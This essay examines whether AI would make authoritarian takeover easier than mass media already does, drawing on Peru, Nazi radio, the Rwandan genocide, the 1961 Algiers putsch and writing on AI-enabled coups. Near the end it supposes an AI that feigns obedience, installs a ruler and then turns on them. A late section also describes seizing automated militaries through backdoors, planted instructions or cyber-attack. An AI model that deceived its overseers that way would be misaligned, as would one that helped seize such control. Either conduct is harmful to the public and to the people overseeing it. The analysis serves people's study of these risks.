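# Whether AI would make authoritarian takeover easier than mass media already does

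## What is being compared

An authoritarian takeover happens when a person or small group gains power over a state that no court, election or rival body can take back. The term covers military coups, presidents who dismantle the limits on their own office, and the years of rule that follow. For about a century, people attempting takeovers have used mass media, which reach a whole population through radio, television and, later, the internet. AI is the newer tool. The term here means machine-learning systems, including face recognition, text classifiers, language models, software agents that carry out tasks on a computer, and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack.

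Whether AI makes takeover easier depends a good deal on what it is compared with and which part of a takeover is being considered.

### Seizing, consolidating and holding

A takeover has three phases, and Peru in the 1990s went through all of them.

Seizing power is the act of breaking with constitutional rule. On 5 April 1992 Alberto Fujimori, elected president of Peru two years earlier, announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and reorganising the courts. The army drove a tank to the steps of Congress, detained opposition leaders and occupied newspapers and broadcasters for about forty hours. Congress followed the constitution, declared Fujimori removed and swore in his vice president, Máximo San Román. The army and most of the public ignored San Román, and he never governed.

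Consolidating means changing the rules and the people in office so that nobody can undo the break. Fujimori's alliance won a majority in a new Congress, which wrote a constitution that let presidents run for re-election.

Holding power is the long phase of a takeover, and Peru has unusually good records of it because its secret-police chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, kept receipts for his bribes and filmed himself paying them. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records to work out how much it cost to disable each check on the government between 1998 and 2000. A majority in Congress cost less than $300,000 a month, the judges roughly $250,000 (a figure that is partly a guess), and television more than $3 million. President Fujimori won a third term in May 2000, in an election many people regarded as rigged. His government fell three and a half months later, after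 a television broadcast showed Montesinos paying an opposition politician to change sides.

In 1992 Fujimori carried out a self-coup, a takeover in which someone who already holds office lawfully removes the limits on it. An ordinary coup comes from elsewhere in the state. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) define it as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the chief executive, and they call it successful if the plotters keep power for seven days. They admit that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it means that the 1991 Soviet coup, which deposed Gorbachev for three days, doesn't count as successful. They excluded 52 candidate events because the ruler himself was the perpetrator. They still use this definition in the running version of their data, to which they added an attempt in Niger in August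 2026.

The line between a self-coup and ordinary political ambition is less clear. In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) uses "self-coup" only for rapid moves, but notes that these overlap with incumbent takeovers, in which a leader gathers power by small, half-legal steps. Incumbent takeovers are common. In *Incumbent takeovers*, Baturo and Tolstrup (2023) count 495 by 279 leaders in 132 countries between 1918 and 2019.

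The distinction matters for AI because the two kinds of plotter start with different resources. A colonel has to pull soldiers away from a sitting president, while the president already controls the chain of command, the budget, the state broadcaster and, in principle, any AI the government has bought.

### The baseline

This report compares an autocrat who has mass media and ordinary computers with the same autocrat who also has AI. The difference between the two is AI's added power. Radio already made it possible for a speech to reach every home on the same evening, so that reach does not count as added power, even if a language model wrote the speech. If twenty speechwriters could have produced the same text, AI's added power is the saving of their salaries and some time.

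Ordinary computing and the data processing that came before it also belong in the baseline. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) note in *From Democracies to Autocracies* that Nazi Germany used IBM's technology to organise the logistics of genocide. In their view, AI extends the reach of authoritarian practices, lowers their cost and makes it harder to hold anyone responsible, but does not originate them. People who accept all of this can still disagree about how much AI adds, since a large enough fall in cost may let a ruler do things that nobody could afford before.

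The line between mass media and AI is blurry in places, because internet platforms have used machine learning for years to decide which posts people see. An autocrat "with the internet but without AI" is therefore partly hypothetical. A workable rule is to count the channel as mass media and the automatic ranking or filtering on it as AI. The power AI adds can also be negative, if AI helps a ruler's opponents more than the ruler or gives the ruler new things to fear.

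### What a ruler has to get done

*The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of research on dictatorship, starts from the observation that no dictator rules alone. Rulers pay supporters, purge rivals, falsify elections, repress, censor and gather information. Together with the everyday running and funding of a state, this work comes down to six jobs, and mass media are useful for about two of them.

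| Job | What mass media can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | Carry one message to everybody, and crowd out others | Convincing people who distrust the source |
| Coordinate supporters | Tell everyone at once where to go and who is winning | Getting people to act on it |
| Watch | Little by broadcasting; internet use leaves records | Reading the records and deciding who is a threat |
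| Punish | Spread threats | Arresting, guarding, shooting |
| Administer | Announce rules | Applying them, case by case |
| Raise revenue | Urge people to pay | Collecting taxes; running mines, ports and firms |

Persuasion has limits even for a ruler who controls all the news, and Egorov and Sonin show why with a small model. Citizens want to keep a strong ruler and remove a weak one. They initially put the chance that the ruler is strong at θ, which is below one half, so without news they would remove the ruler. The ruler arranges in advance for the news to report strength always when the ruler is strong and sometimes when the ruler is weak. Citizens go along with a favourable report as long as it is at least as likely to come from a strong ruler as from a weak one. The ruler can therefore disguise weakness in at most a fraction θ/(1−θ) of the cases in which the ruler is weak, and survive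 with an overall probability of at most 2θ.

Suppose θ is 0.3. The ruler can then pass off weakness as strength three times in seven, and survives 60% of the time where the alternative was never. That is a big gain. But a ruler who lies more often than this gains nothing by it, because citizens stop believing good news at all. The ceiling depends on what people thought beforehand, and a cheaper or faster channel does not raise it. (The model has one public report and one shared prior belief, so messages tailored to each reader might get round the limit. Whether they do in practice is a matter for experiments.)

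Broadcasting is strongest as a tool for coordination because it creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019) excerpts an interview in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh describes how this works among soldiers. When a coup begins, each unit has to pick a side, and soldiers want above all to avoid fighting one another. A competent plotter therefore claims on air that the whole military has already joined and that resistance is futile. Even if the claim is false at first, it becomes true if enough officers think the other officers believe it and fall into line.

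The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, a review of Singh's book on coups, stresses how hard it is for people on the ground to tell whether a coup will succeed, and how dangerous it is to guess wrong. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* traces his argument to Michael Chwe, whose work explains public rituals as ways of producing common knowledge. A thousand private messages would not have the same effect as one broadcast, because each officer would get the message but could not be sure that the others had. This is a reason to doubt that AI's ability to write personal messages would help much in producing common knowledge.

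The other four jobs are different. A broadcast can frighten a tax evader, but somebody still has to go through the accounts.

### Accomplices

An accomplice is anyone whose cooperation a ruler needs. Accomplices can be roughly sorted by what they supply. Soldiers, police and prison guards supply force; officials, judges and technicians supply administration; and taxpayers, workers and the owners of firms supply revenue. Some fit more than one group. Montesinos's television owners fit best under administration, because he was paying them to run a public function on his orders. The word doesn't imply enthusiasm or guilt, so an oil worker who turns up for a shift because the family has to eat is also an accomplice.

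A ruler can replace many accomplices if they are lost one at a time. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors use the term "winning coalition" for the narrower group whose support the ruler needs to stay in office. In some regimes it may be a few dozen generals and party bosses.

Defection means that accomplices refuse orders, stand aside or change sides, as happened in Peru in 2022. On 7 December President Pedro Castillo, whom Congress was about to remove, declared Congress dissolved and imposed a curfew, much as Fujimori had done thirty years before with the army's support. Castillo could address the whole country, as Fujimori could, but the armed forces and the police stayed with Congress, and he was under arrest by the end of the day.

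Rulers remain in danger even after they are established. Egorov and Sonin cite a count by the political scientist Milan Svolik, in which coups brought down 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. This danger creates many of the difficult choices for rulers that their survey describes. Competent subordinates run things better but are more likely to betray the ruler, and money spent on loyalists cannot be spent on the secret police.

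### Recruiting accomplices and needing fewer of them

Most of the dispute turns on one distinction. Mass media can recruit willing accomplices. AI might reduce the number a ruler needs.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a ruler needs 100,000 police to hold the cities, but only 80,000 will serve. Radio can win over another 20,000 by convincing them that the regime is right or that it will win anyway. Automated surveillance could instead let 80,000 officers do the work of 100,000. The two rulers would look equally secure at first, but the one who used radio would still depend on 20,000 extra recruits who could change their minds and defect.

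AI can also recruit supporters, by writing propaganda or arguing with doubters. In that role it does the same job as radio, and the question is one of degree. Economists have measured how much radio helped the Nazis, which gives a baseline for comparison. Machines reduced the number of people a ruler needed long before AI existed; one machine-gunner can hold off a crowd. AI would be new if it took over the judgement as well as the physical work, deciding whom to track, which file is suspicious and when to fire.

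Buying accomplices is expensive and makes a ruler vulnerable. Montesinos paid for editorial control of the news and still had to run a network so large that more than 1,400 Peruvians later faced criminal charges over it. Any of them might have exposed him. A ruler who could have done the same work with fifty people and AI would have been safer, as long as the fifty stayed loyal and the AI worked.

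### The AI of 2026 and AI that could do any human job

Many claims about AI and dictatorship could be true only of AI that can do any human job. That includes desk work, such as running a tax office, and physical work, such as patrolling a street and repairing the machines that do these jobs. No such system exists yet.

AI in 2026 does particular tasks, some of them extremely well, inside organisations that people run. Sania and colleagues followed six government systems from conception to use, including number-plate readers in the United States, face-recognition vans in Britain and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in China. They describe a dramatic fall in the money and labour needed for mass surveillance. These systems still involve many people, and Sania and colleagues trace the harm to choices by developers, administrators and users, including users who disregarded the rules on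 human oversight.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that automated militaries could make coups more likely, because whoever controlled the software would control the army. A foreign enemy, an employee of the company that built the system, or a leader already in office might gain that control through a hidden backdoor, instructions planted by an insider, or a cyber-attack. This reasoning is fairly convincing for an army of machines, but it does not apply to a country that has face-recognition cameras and human soldiers.

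The opposite argument often depends just as heavily on future AI. According to *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because a regime cannot jail or frighten an autonomous agent, and "machine loyalty" is not loyalty in the human sense. The same technology would also leave the regime with a mass of redundant and resentful workers. This argument, too, assumes systems far more independent than a number-plate reader.

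Many cases fall between the two kinds of AI. A ruler needs to automate only enough of the jobs where a refusal would bring down the regime. That number will differ between a petrostate with a small palace guard and a large industrial country that depends on taxes.

One view is that AI adds little, because mass media already gave autocrats most of what they can use and the rest of ruling still takes people. A second view is that AI differs in kind from mass media, because it can replace the soldiers, police and officials whose refusal can stop a takeover. A third is that a ruler with AI still depends on other people to build the machines, keep them running and produce the wealth that pays for them.

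## The case that mass media already gave autocrats most of what they can use

People who think AI adds little point to how much control twentieth-century dictators achieved with paper files, telephones and radio. In July 1937 the Soviet secret police gave each of its regional offices a quota of people to shoot and another of people to send to the camps. Many offices asked for higher quotas. By the end of 1938 the state had executed roughly 680,000 people. In April 1975 the Khmer Rouge used rifles and loudspeakers to empty Phnom Penh within days, though refugees had swollen its population to around two million. If regimes could control people this completely without computers, they argue, AI doesn't have much left to add.

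The rest of the argument relies on two claims. The first is that the audience limits what propaganda can achieve, whatever technology carries it. In Egorov and Sonin's model, for example, the ceiling depends on what citizens believed beforehand. The second is that political support decides whether a takeover succeeds. Fujimori in 1992 and Castillo in 2022 could both speak to all of Peru, but the army backed only Fujimori.

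The historical regimes show that AI would not make total control possible for the first time. But they needed enormous numbers of police, informers and guards, so we can learn little from them about a technology that might let a ruler manage with fewer.

### Who makes the argument

Hardly anybody defends the whole argument in one place, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor supply its general outlook in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which transformed societies gradually as people and organisations worked out how to use them. According to *Grounded Scaling* (2026), which disputes their conclusion, they reason that institutions and regulation set the pace at which people adopt AI, so its effects arrive without a sudden jump. By that reasoning, a dictatorship's interior ministry with chaotic files and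 badly trained staff would be slow to get much out of AI.

Relying on slow adoption has two problems. First, *Grounded Scaling* predicts that AI agents will improve abruptly once their surroundings let software check their work reliably, so a regime might see little benefit for years and then a lot soon afterwards. Second, the things that slow adoption may be weaker in a dictatorship. A hospital has to worry about lawsuits if its software makes mistakes, but a secret police force that doesn't mind arresting innocent people can tolerate a high error rate.

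Narayanan and Kapoor's work supports the claim that AI's effects will be slow and familiar, which is weaker than the claim that they will be small. They don't conclude that autocrats will gain little. Their essay lists mass surveillance, concentration of power and support for authoritarian rule among the risks of ordinary AI, and they think these deserve more attention if AI is a normal technology. Narayanan adds in his talk slides, *AI Normal Technology*, that many proposed defences against superintelligence would themselves concentrate power in companies and governments.

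The communication researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, with the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, argued in 2023 that people overestimate the danger of AI-written misinformation. They said falsehoods were already plentiful and easy to produce, and that the number of people who wanted to read them limited their influence. People usually accept a false story because it fits what they already think, so better-made fakes would not change much either. Anyone sending messages tailored to individuals would still have to reach those individuals and get their attention. In 2025, Simon and Altay made a similar case about elections.

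Their reasoning applies best to countries where readers can choose among many sources. A ruler who has closed the other newspapers gets attention far more easily. That ruler is more like the people who ran German radio after January 1933, and economists have measured what they achieved.

### Radio and the Nazi vote

A radio signal weakens with distance and behind hills, so two similar German towns could have very different reception for reasons unrelated to politics. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) treated these differences as a natural experiment. If the Nazi vote grew at different rates in places that were alike except for their reception, radio was the likely cause.

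German radio carried little politics in its early years. Around 1929 the Weimar government began broadcasting political news that favoured it, and Nazi support then grew more slowly in places with good reception. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930, instead of the 18.2% they won.

The second change came on 30 January 1933, when President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor and the Nazis took control of radio. By the election of 5 March, the effect of radio had reversed. Without those five weeks of Nazi broadcasts, the party would have received 41.0% of the vote instead of 43.9%. Radio then helped the Nazis build and run a dictatorship. Broadcasts helped the party enrol members, and later incited antisemitic acts and led ordinary people to denounce Jews to the authorities.

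These reversals make the results more convincing. Some hidden difference between towns with good reception and other towns might have lowered the Nazi vote or raised it, but it is hard to think of one that would have done both within three years, and switched just when the broadcasters changed sides.

The national totals need more caution, because they use comparisons between places to estimate how Germany as a whole would have voted with no radio or with different radio. Taken at face value, they imply that radio lowered the Nazi vote by 4.1 percentage points in 1930, nearly a fifth of what it would otherwise have been, and raised it by 2.9 points in 1933. On paper, the 1933 gain gave the Nazis and their conservative coalition partners a majority. The partners won about 8%, which brought the two parties to just under 52% together. Without the radio campaign, they would have had about 49%.

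Hitler would probably have consolidated power even without radio. By the March 1933 election, he was already chancellor, an emergency decree had suspended civil liberties, and Nazi storm troopers were serving as auxiliary police in Prussia. The law that let him govern without parliament required a two-thirds majority, which he got by keeping the Communist deputies out of the chamber and persuading the Catholic Centre Party to vote for it. Radio did not make him chancellor either. The Nazis won a third of the vote in November 1932, when they did not control the broadcasts, and conservative politicians then persuaded President Hindenburg to appoint him. This sequence fits the claim that political support decides takeovers and radio helps the winner afterwards.

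Prior opinion made a large difference too. Adena and colleagues measured the effect of antisemitic broadcasts partly by counting denunciations and hostile letters to *Der Stürmer*, an antisemitic newspaper. The broadcasts worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism, and they reduced such acts where antisemitism had historically been low.

This backfiring is good evidence that listeners didn't passively accept what they heard. It also shows a weakness of broadcasting that AI might remove, which is that a transmitter sends the same speech to receptive and hostile towns. Someone who could tell the towns apart might send antisemitic messages to the receptive ones and something else to the hostile ones, keeping the gains and avoiding the losses. Experiments on AI persuasion can test whether AI does this well enough to matter.

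### Goebbels's boasts

The measured effects are much smaller than the Nazis claimed. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) quotes Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, calling radio "the most important instrument of mass influence that exists anywhere". At the Nuremberg trials Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, said that radio and loudspeakers had deprived 80 million people of independent thought. Both men had reasons to exaggerate. Goebbels's standing with Hitler depended on the importance of propaganda, and Speer was on trial for his life, so it suited him to describe a whole nation as powerless to resist propaganda.

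The dates don't fit the legend very well either. The regime sold a cheap radio, the *Volksempfänger* (people's receiver), so that more Germans could hear its broadcasts. But it first showed the set in August 1933, a month after banning every other party, when the takeover was largely over. During the war, many Germans used their sets to listen to foreign stations, although they could be sent to a concentration camp for it.

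The historian Ian Kershaw argued in the 1980s that Nazi propaganda succeeded mainly where it built on existing resentments, and did badly when it contradicted people's beliefs or experience. He relied on reports on popular opinion, and his conclusion is more credible because Adena and colleagues reached much the same result about antisemitism using radio signal strength. Propaganda can still do harm without converting everybody, because a regime that wants denunciations needs only a few willing neighbours on each street.

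### One station in Rwanda

The Rwandan genocide of 1994 is the hardest case to explain for anyone who thinks propaganda has little effect. Between April and July, militias, soldiers and civilians from the Hutu majority killed at least half a million people from the Tutsi minority. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a station that Hutu extremists had set up the year before, called for the extermination of the Tutsi. It had won a large audience with popular music, gossip and phone-in programmes. After the extremists took over the government in April, the station also made clear that the state would not punish people who killed Tutsi or took their property.

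Hills block radio signals, so Yanagizawa-Drott used Rwanda's terrain to compare villages with better and worse reception, as other researchers have used distance from a transmitter. He calculated how much of each village could receive the station, and compared this with the number of people whom local courts later prosecuted. The courts prosecuted about 77,000 people for organised violence, mostly by militias, and 432,000 for violence by individuals. Participation was 12 to 13% higher where radio coverage was one standard deviation greater, or roughly 23 percentage points. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, had no effect. This suggests that the content of the broadcasts increased participation, and that villages with good reception weren't already more violent.

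He attributes about 51,000 perpetrators across the country to RTLM, or 10% of the total. About 22,000 of them belonged to the militias, the organised category, where they made up nearly 30% of all perpetrators. The remaining 29,000 or so made up only about 7% of the individual perpetrators, who acted outside the militias.

About 6,000 of the 22,000 in the militia figure came from radio reception in their own villages. The other 16,000 came from spillovers, meaning that militia violence rose in a village when its neighbours could hear the station. There were no spillovers for individual violence. Yanagizawa-Drott thinks the broadcasts won over a small number of influential local people, who then went to nearby villages and recruited others face to face. If he is right, most of the station's effect on the militias depended on face-to-face recruitment, which the station could not do itself.

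The sharpest criticism of Yanagizawa-Drott concerns how he measured listening. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, points out that reception in a village doesn't show who heard the programmes. Studies of Zambia and Kenya describe people carrying portable radios to the fields and listening together in bars and markets. Rwandan farmers often worked on slopes, where reception was better than in the valleys. A third of Rwandan households owned a radio, yet by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure only a fifth of the population had reception. One militia member picked up the station from the roof of his shop in the mornings, then told people what he had heard. Adena and colleagues could check signal strength against local radio subscriptions, but Yanagizawa-Drott had no comparable data.

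Danning also tested whether radio reception helps predict violence. He fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three quarters of the villages, used it to predict violence in the rest, and repeated this on a hundred random splits of the data. Including radio reception did not improve the model's predictions. Given two villages, it identified the more violent one 64.4% of the time with reception included and 64.5% of the time without it.

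Other research on Rwanda suggests the same. When the political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 perpetrators, most said local people had mobilised them, and he notes that the most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing. The sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm studied communes, which are larger than villages, and found no significant link between RTLM coverage and the level of killing, although her previous work had linked coverage to killing starting sooner.

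Random errors in measuring who listened would usually make a real effect look smaller, so poor measurement alone doesn't explain a false positive. It could if reception tracked something else about a village, such as how many people lived on hillsides, and Danning gives reasons to suspect this. His prediction test is less decisive than it sounds, because a cause that accounts for a tenth of the violence can easily be hidden by everything else that makes one village more violent than another. Danning, who did the work while employed by a free-speech organisation, accepts that the broadcasts probably had some effect and that the station helped killers find particular victims. The figure of 51,000 is best read as an uncertain estimate of a real effect. It doesn't show that radio caused the genocide, and Yanagizawa-Drott doesn't claim that it does.

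Research on other countries also suggests that the effects of broadcasts are hard to control. Danning mentions a study in which Croatian villages with better reception of Serbian radio gave more support to extreme nationalist parties, which is presumably not what the broadcasters wanted. Other researchers used sunspot interference with the BBC's wartime signal in Italy to link its broadcasts to resistance activity. But West German television had no measurable connection with protests in East Germany.

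### Why plotters seize the radio station

Besides trying to change minds, RTLM announced that the state would not punish killers. This told people who already wanted to kill that they could do so safely, and that others had heard the same thing. Military plotters use radio similarly. Naunihal Singh describes how they claim on air that the whole army has already joined them.

An example with invented numbers shows why a broadcast can do more than an argument. Suppose a battalion commander gains 2 by joining a coup that succeeds and loses 10 by joining one that fails, since failed plotters may face a firing squad. A commander who stays loyal loses nothing if the coup fails but loses 3 if it succeeds, because the new rulers will remember who didn't join. If the commander puts the coup's chance of success at *p*, joining is worth 2*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 12*p* − 10, and staying loyal is worth −3*p*.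 Joining is therefore better only when *p* is above two thirds.

If the plotters persuade the commander that their cause is just, and this raises the gain from a successful coup from 2 to 3, the chance of success the commander requires falls from 67% to about 63%. A commander who thinks the coup has a 30% chance still won't join. Common knowledge is more valuable to the plotters, because a broadcast that makes all the commanders expect one another to join could lift that 30% to 90% within minutes. It would work even on a commander who dislikes the plotters.

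The broadcasting station itself also matters. Governments guard it, so plotters who get on the air have already shown some strength. Circulating a cloned voice of the army chief online doesn't show that strength. If officers know how easy such fakes are to make, they may also hesitate over a genuine announcement. For this purpose, AI could be a net hindrance, at least to anyone who relies on sounding official.

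Controlling a transmitter doesn't guarantee success. In January 2019 soldiers in Gabon took over the state radio station before dawn and called on the population to rise up, but loyal forces retook the building within hours. Singh's theory is also hard to test in general, because the plotters who reach the microphone tend to be the stronger ones already, so it is hard to know how much the broadcast contributes. A case in which both sides had a transmitter is useful for this reason.

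### Algiers, April 1961

On the night of 21 April 1961, French Foreign Legion parachutists seized Algiers for a group of retired generals who wanted to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up French rule in Algeria. The generals took the city's radio station and announced that the army now controlled the territory, much as Singh's theory implies they should.

Two days later de Gaulle appeared on television and radio in his general's uniform. He forbade every French citizen, and above all every soldier, to carry out the plotters' orders. Conscripts in Algeria heard him on small transistor radios in their barracks. Many then refused to obey officers who had joined the revolt, and some actively obstructed them. By 26 April the putsch had collapsed.

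De Gaulle's broadcast worked as the plotters had hoped theirs would. A conscript who disobeyed alone risked punishment, but after the speech each conscript knew that the others had heard the same order, that the government in Paris was still standing and that refusing to obey the generals was lawful. The message was also welcome, because most conscripts wanted to go home, and in a referendum that January about three quarters of voters had backed de Gaulle's policy of letting Algeria decide its own future. If the conscripts had shared the generals' hopes for French Algeria, the speech might have achieved little.

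The transistor radios were only part of the reason for the result. Many senior officers had hesitated from the start, and several important commanders never joined. But the radios did matter. Officers could switch off the set in their mess, but a cheap portable radio let Paris reach a nineteen-year-old conscript without going through the chain of command. This is a difficulty for the view that technology adds little, although here the new technology helped the side opposing the takeover.

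### From radio to AI

If a ruler used AI only to improve the output of existing broadcasters, the German results suggest that he would gain little support. In January 1933 control of the radio passed from the Nazis' opponents to the Nazis, which is about as large a change of content as possible, and it moved the national vote by roughly three points in five weeks. Better scripts for a station that already supports the ruler are a smaller change, so they should move the vote by less.

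This reasoning is sound, but the national figures are low partly because few people could listen. Only about a quarter of German households had a radio in early 1933, and Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that RTLM's signal reached about a fifth of Rwandans. The effect on people who did listen must have been larger than the national figures. Phones and television now reach nearly everyone in most countries, so a ruler today could expect more from the same propaganda. This is consistent with the view that AI adds little, because the extra reach comes from mass media and should be counted as part of what autocrats already have.

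A harder problem for them is that small effects can decide close contests. Hitler's coalition won a majority by only about two percentage points, less than the roughly three it owed to radio. In a coup, the decisive audience may be a few dozen commanders, and the average effect on the whole population is almost no guide to how they will react. A modest advantage from AI could therefore matter a great deal to a ruler on some occasions and not at all on most. The advantage would also depend on who else has the same tool. During the 1961 Algiers putsch, de Gaulle used radio to order soldiers not to obey the rebel generals.

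The evidence is also narrower than the conclusion drawn from it. The studies of Germany and Rwanda measure the effects of hearing a message, and Singh's theory explains how one message can align many people at once. This work covers persuasion and coordination, the two tasks mass media already helped with. The claim that AI adds little to those tasks is well supported, though there is some doubt about messages tailored to individuals. For watching, punishing, administering and raising revenue, the only support is that earlier dictators managed without AI. They managed because people did the work. In Rwanda, RTLM could name a victim and read out a car's number plate, but people still had to staff the roadblocks.

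## The case that AI is different because it can replace accomplices

A sufficiently capable machine could replace the guards at a roadblock, which a radio station can't do. The idea that machines might free a ruler from depending on other people is much older than AI.

### Hume's guards and Arendt's robots

In the 1740s the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked in *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary* why the many submit so easily to the few. He reasoned that the governed always have more force because they outnumber their governors, so rulers have nothing to support them but opinion. Even a military despot, such as a sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome, could drive unarmed subjects like animals but had to lead his own slave soldiers or bodyguards "like men, by their opinion".

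Hume thought fear could not be the foundation of a tyrant's power, because one man's bodily strength doesn't reach very far. People who obey a tyrant out of fear are afraid of the others who would carry out his order to punish them. Those others may obey for the same reason, so the tyrant's power depends on what each person believes the rest will do. Officers in a coup reason in much the same way when they join the side they expect the other officers to join.

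More than two centuries later, the political philosopher Hannah Arendt named an exception in *Reflections on Violence* (1969), an early version of *On Violence*. She used "power" for what people can do by acting together, and "violence" for what someone can do with weapons. Power needs numbers, while violence can partly do without them. She argued that governments have always had far better weapons than rebels, so improvements in weapons made hardly any difference to revolutions. Revolutions became possible when soldiers and police stopped obeying. The weapons could then change hands very quickly, as they did within hours in Hungary in 1956.

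In her account, even a totalitarian ruler needs a secret police and its informers. Slaveholders, whose slaves outnumbered them, depended more on solidarity with one another than on whips and guns. Only robot soldiers could end this dependence on other people, because they would replace human soldiers and might let one man destroy anyone he pleased by pushing a button.

Arendt also repeated a forecast that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". More than half a century later, armies still consist mostly of people. That is a good reason to distrust any predicted date for robot soldiers, but it doesn't affect her reasoning about what they would do if they existed.

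Her exception is also narrower than it looks, because she thought violence could destroy power but never create it. An army of robots could kill everyone in a tax office, but it couldn't make the office work. A ruler who had replaced only the soldiers would still need officials, engineers and farmers.

In the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), Roger Berkowitz applied Arendt's passage to drones. He accepted that people must build, program and maintain drones, and that no tyrant is fully independent. But he thought an electrician could justify repairing a machine far more easily than a secret policeman could justify arresting and killing dissenters. If he is right, counting accomplices understates how much automation helps a ruler, because people may be less likely to refuse the jobs that remain.

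### From soldiers to everyone else

Later writers extended the argument from soldiers to the rest of society. Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, connected the rise of democracy with industrialisation and suggested that automation could reverse that rise. Elites have had reasons to accept democracy when they needed ordinary people's work, since a strike or an uprising would hurt them badly. If machines did the work, a strike would barely affect them. People without wages would also demand more redistribution, which would make democracy more expensive for the owners of the machines.

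The history of democracy gives this pessimism some support. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay, notes that after Rome became an empire, democracies spent about three tenths of recorded history as, at best, local governments, minor regional powers or parts of larger autocratic states. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, likewise attributes modern democracy to an unusual set of conditions that may not last. But the link between needing workers and giving them political rights is loose. The Soviet Union needed an enormous industrial workforce but denied those workers any real vote for seventy years.

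*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a state could stop depending on its people without anyone plotting a takeover. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff the administration. The paper draws on the historian Charles Tilly to argue that this need encouraged states to provide schools and extend political rights. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, so a government that ruined its workers would wreck its own finances. If AI did most of the work, each ministry could replace its staff for ordinary reasons such as cost, speed or foreign competition. The government would gradually lose its practical reasons to care what citizens wanted.

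The argument's closest existing example is the rentier state, which lives on oil revenue or similar income instead of taxing its people. Its government can use that money to buy the loyalty of elites and the army. Oil wealth hasn't made Norway authoritarian, though Norway was a democracy long before it found oil. A 2011 study by the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. The comparison is also imperfect because a ruler who pays guards with oil money still needs the guards. Rulers of oil states often spend lavishly on their citizens, perhaps because they still worry about revolt.

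In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that today's autocracies need people to carry out repression, that people often have limits on how cruel they will be, and that AI would have no such limits. Amodei is not a neutral observer, because Anthropic sells AI to governments and he thinks democracies need powerful AI for their defence. But he also included AI companies among those who might abuse this power.

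### The argument step by step

Taken together, these writers offer an argument with six steps:

1. Rulers need many people to carry out their orders.
2. Those people sometimes refuse.
3. Fear of refusal restrains rulers.
4. AI can do those people's work.
5. Someone can build AI that obeys one person.
6. A ruler with such AI therefore escapes the restraint.

The first three are claims about history, and the next two are forecasts. The conclusion follows only if nothing else restrains the ruler.

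Rulers have needed many accomplices, but they can usually replace them one at a time, so accomplices have little influence unless they refuse together. Rulers plant informers and set up rival security forces to prevent this. AI surveillance could therefore weaken this restraint on rulers without replacing any soldiers, by making it too dangerous for soldiers to talk to each other.

People do sometimes refuse, as French conscripts did in Algeria in 1961 and the Peruvian army did in 2022. A sceptic can answer that they refuse mainly when they already expect the ruler to lose. Pedro Castillo had little support in Congress or the army before he tried to dissolve Congress, so his generals may have refused because he was already weak. If so, obedient machines would add little for strong rulers, who already have obedient people. They would most help weak rulers whose takeovers now fail, which is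 still worrying.

The claim that fear of refusal restrains rulers is the hardest of the historical claims to check, because much of the evidence would be orders that rulers never gave. Arendt offered one suggestive case. During the protests and strikes of May 1968, President de Gaulle secretly left Paris to see General Jacques Massu, who commanded the French forces in Germany. She argued that he could have stayed in Paris if commands had been enough. He went to ask for support, and he had to offer concessions to get it. A few weeks later he freed Raoul Salan, one of the generals behind the Algiers putsch, though it is disputed whether this was part of a bargain.

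Rulers who fear their own officers can also become more violent. Stalin had thousands of his officers shot or imprisoned in the late 1930s, and a ruler who didn't need officers would have less reason to do that. Automation might therefore protect the people around the ruler from purges while removing the protection that everyone else gets from the ruler's need for accomplices. Total violence might not rise in every country, but ordinary citizens would be worse off.

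Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest defence of the forecast that AI can do accomplices' work. They calculate that if AI became as efficient as the human brain, companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030, each working around the clock. They also cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate, which mass production might bring below $1. These figures show that machine labour could be cheap once it worked, but not that it will work. A system that does 95% of a police officer's tasks may still need an officer for the rest, and those tasks, such as entering a house or facing a crowd, could be the ones an officer might refuse.

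If engineers can control what an AI does, they can build it to obey one person, or to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. Forethought accepts that AI would not be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, and expects pressure to make it follow laws and ethical norms. But whoever controls the AI may not want it to be lawful, because that person may be the one planning the coup. A coup could also succeed with an AI that engineers can't control. The ruler couldn't rely on such a system, but it could pretend to obey, put the ruler in power and turn on them afterwards.

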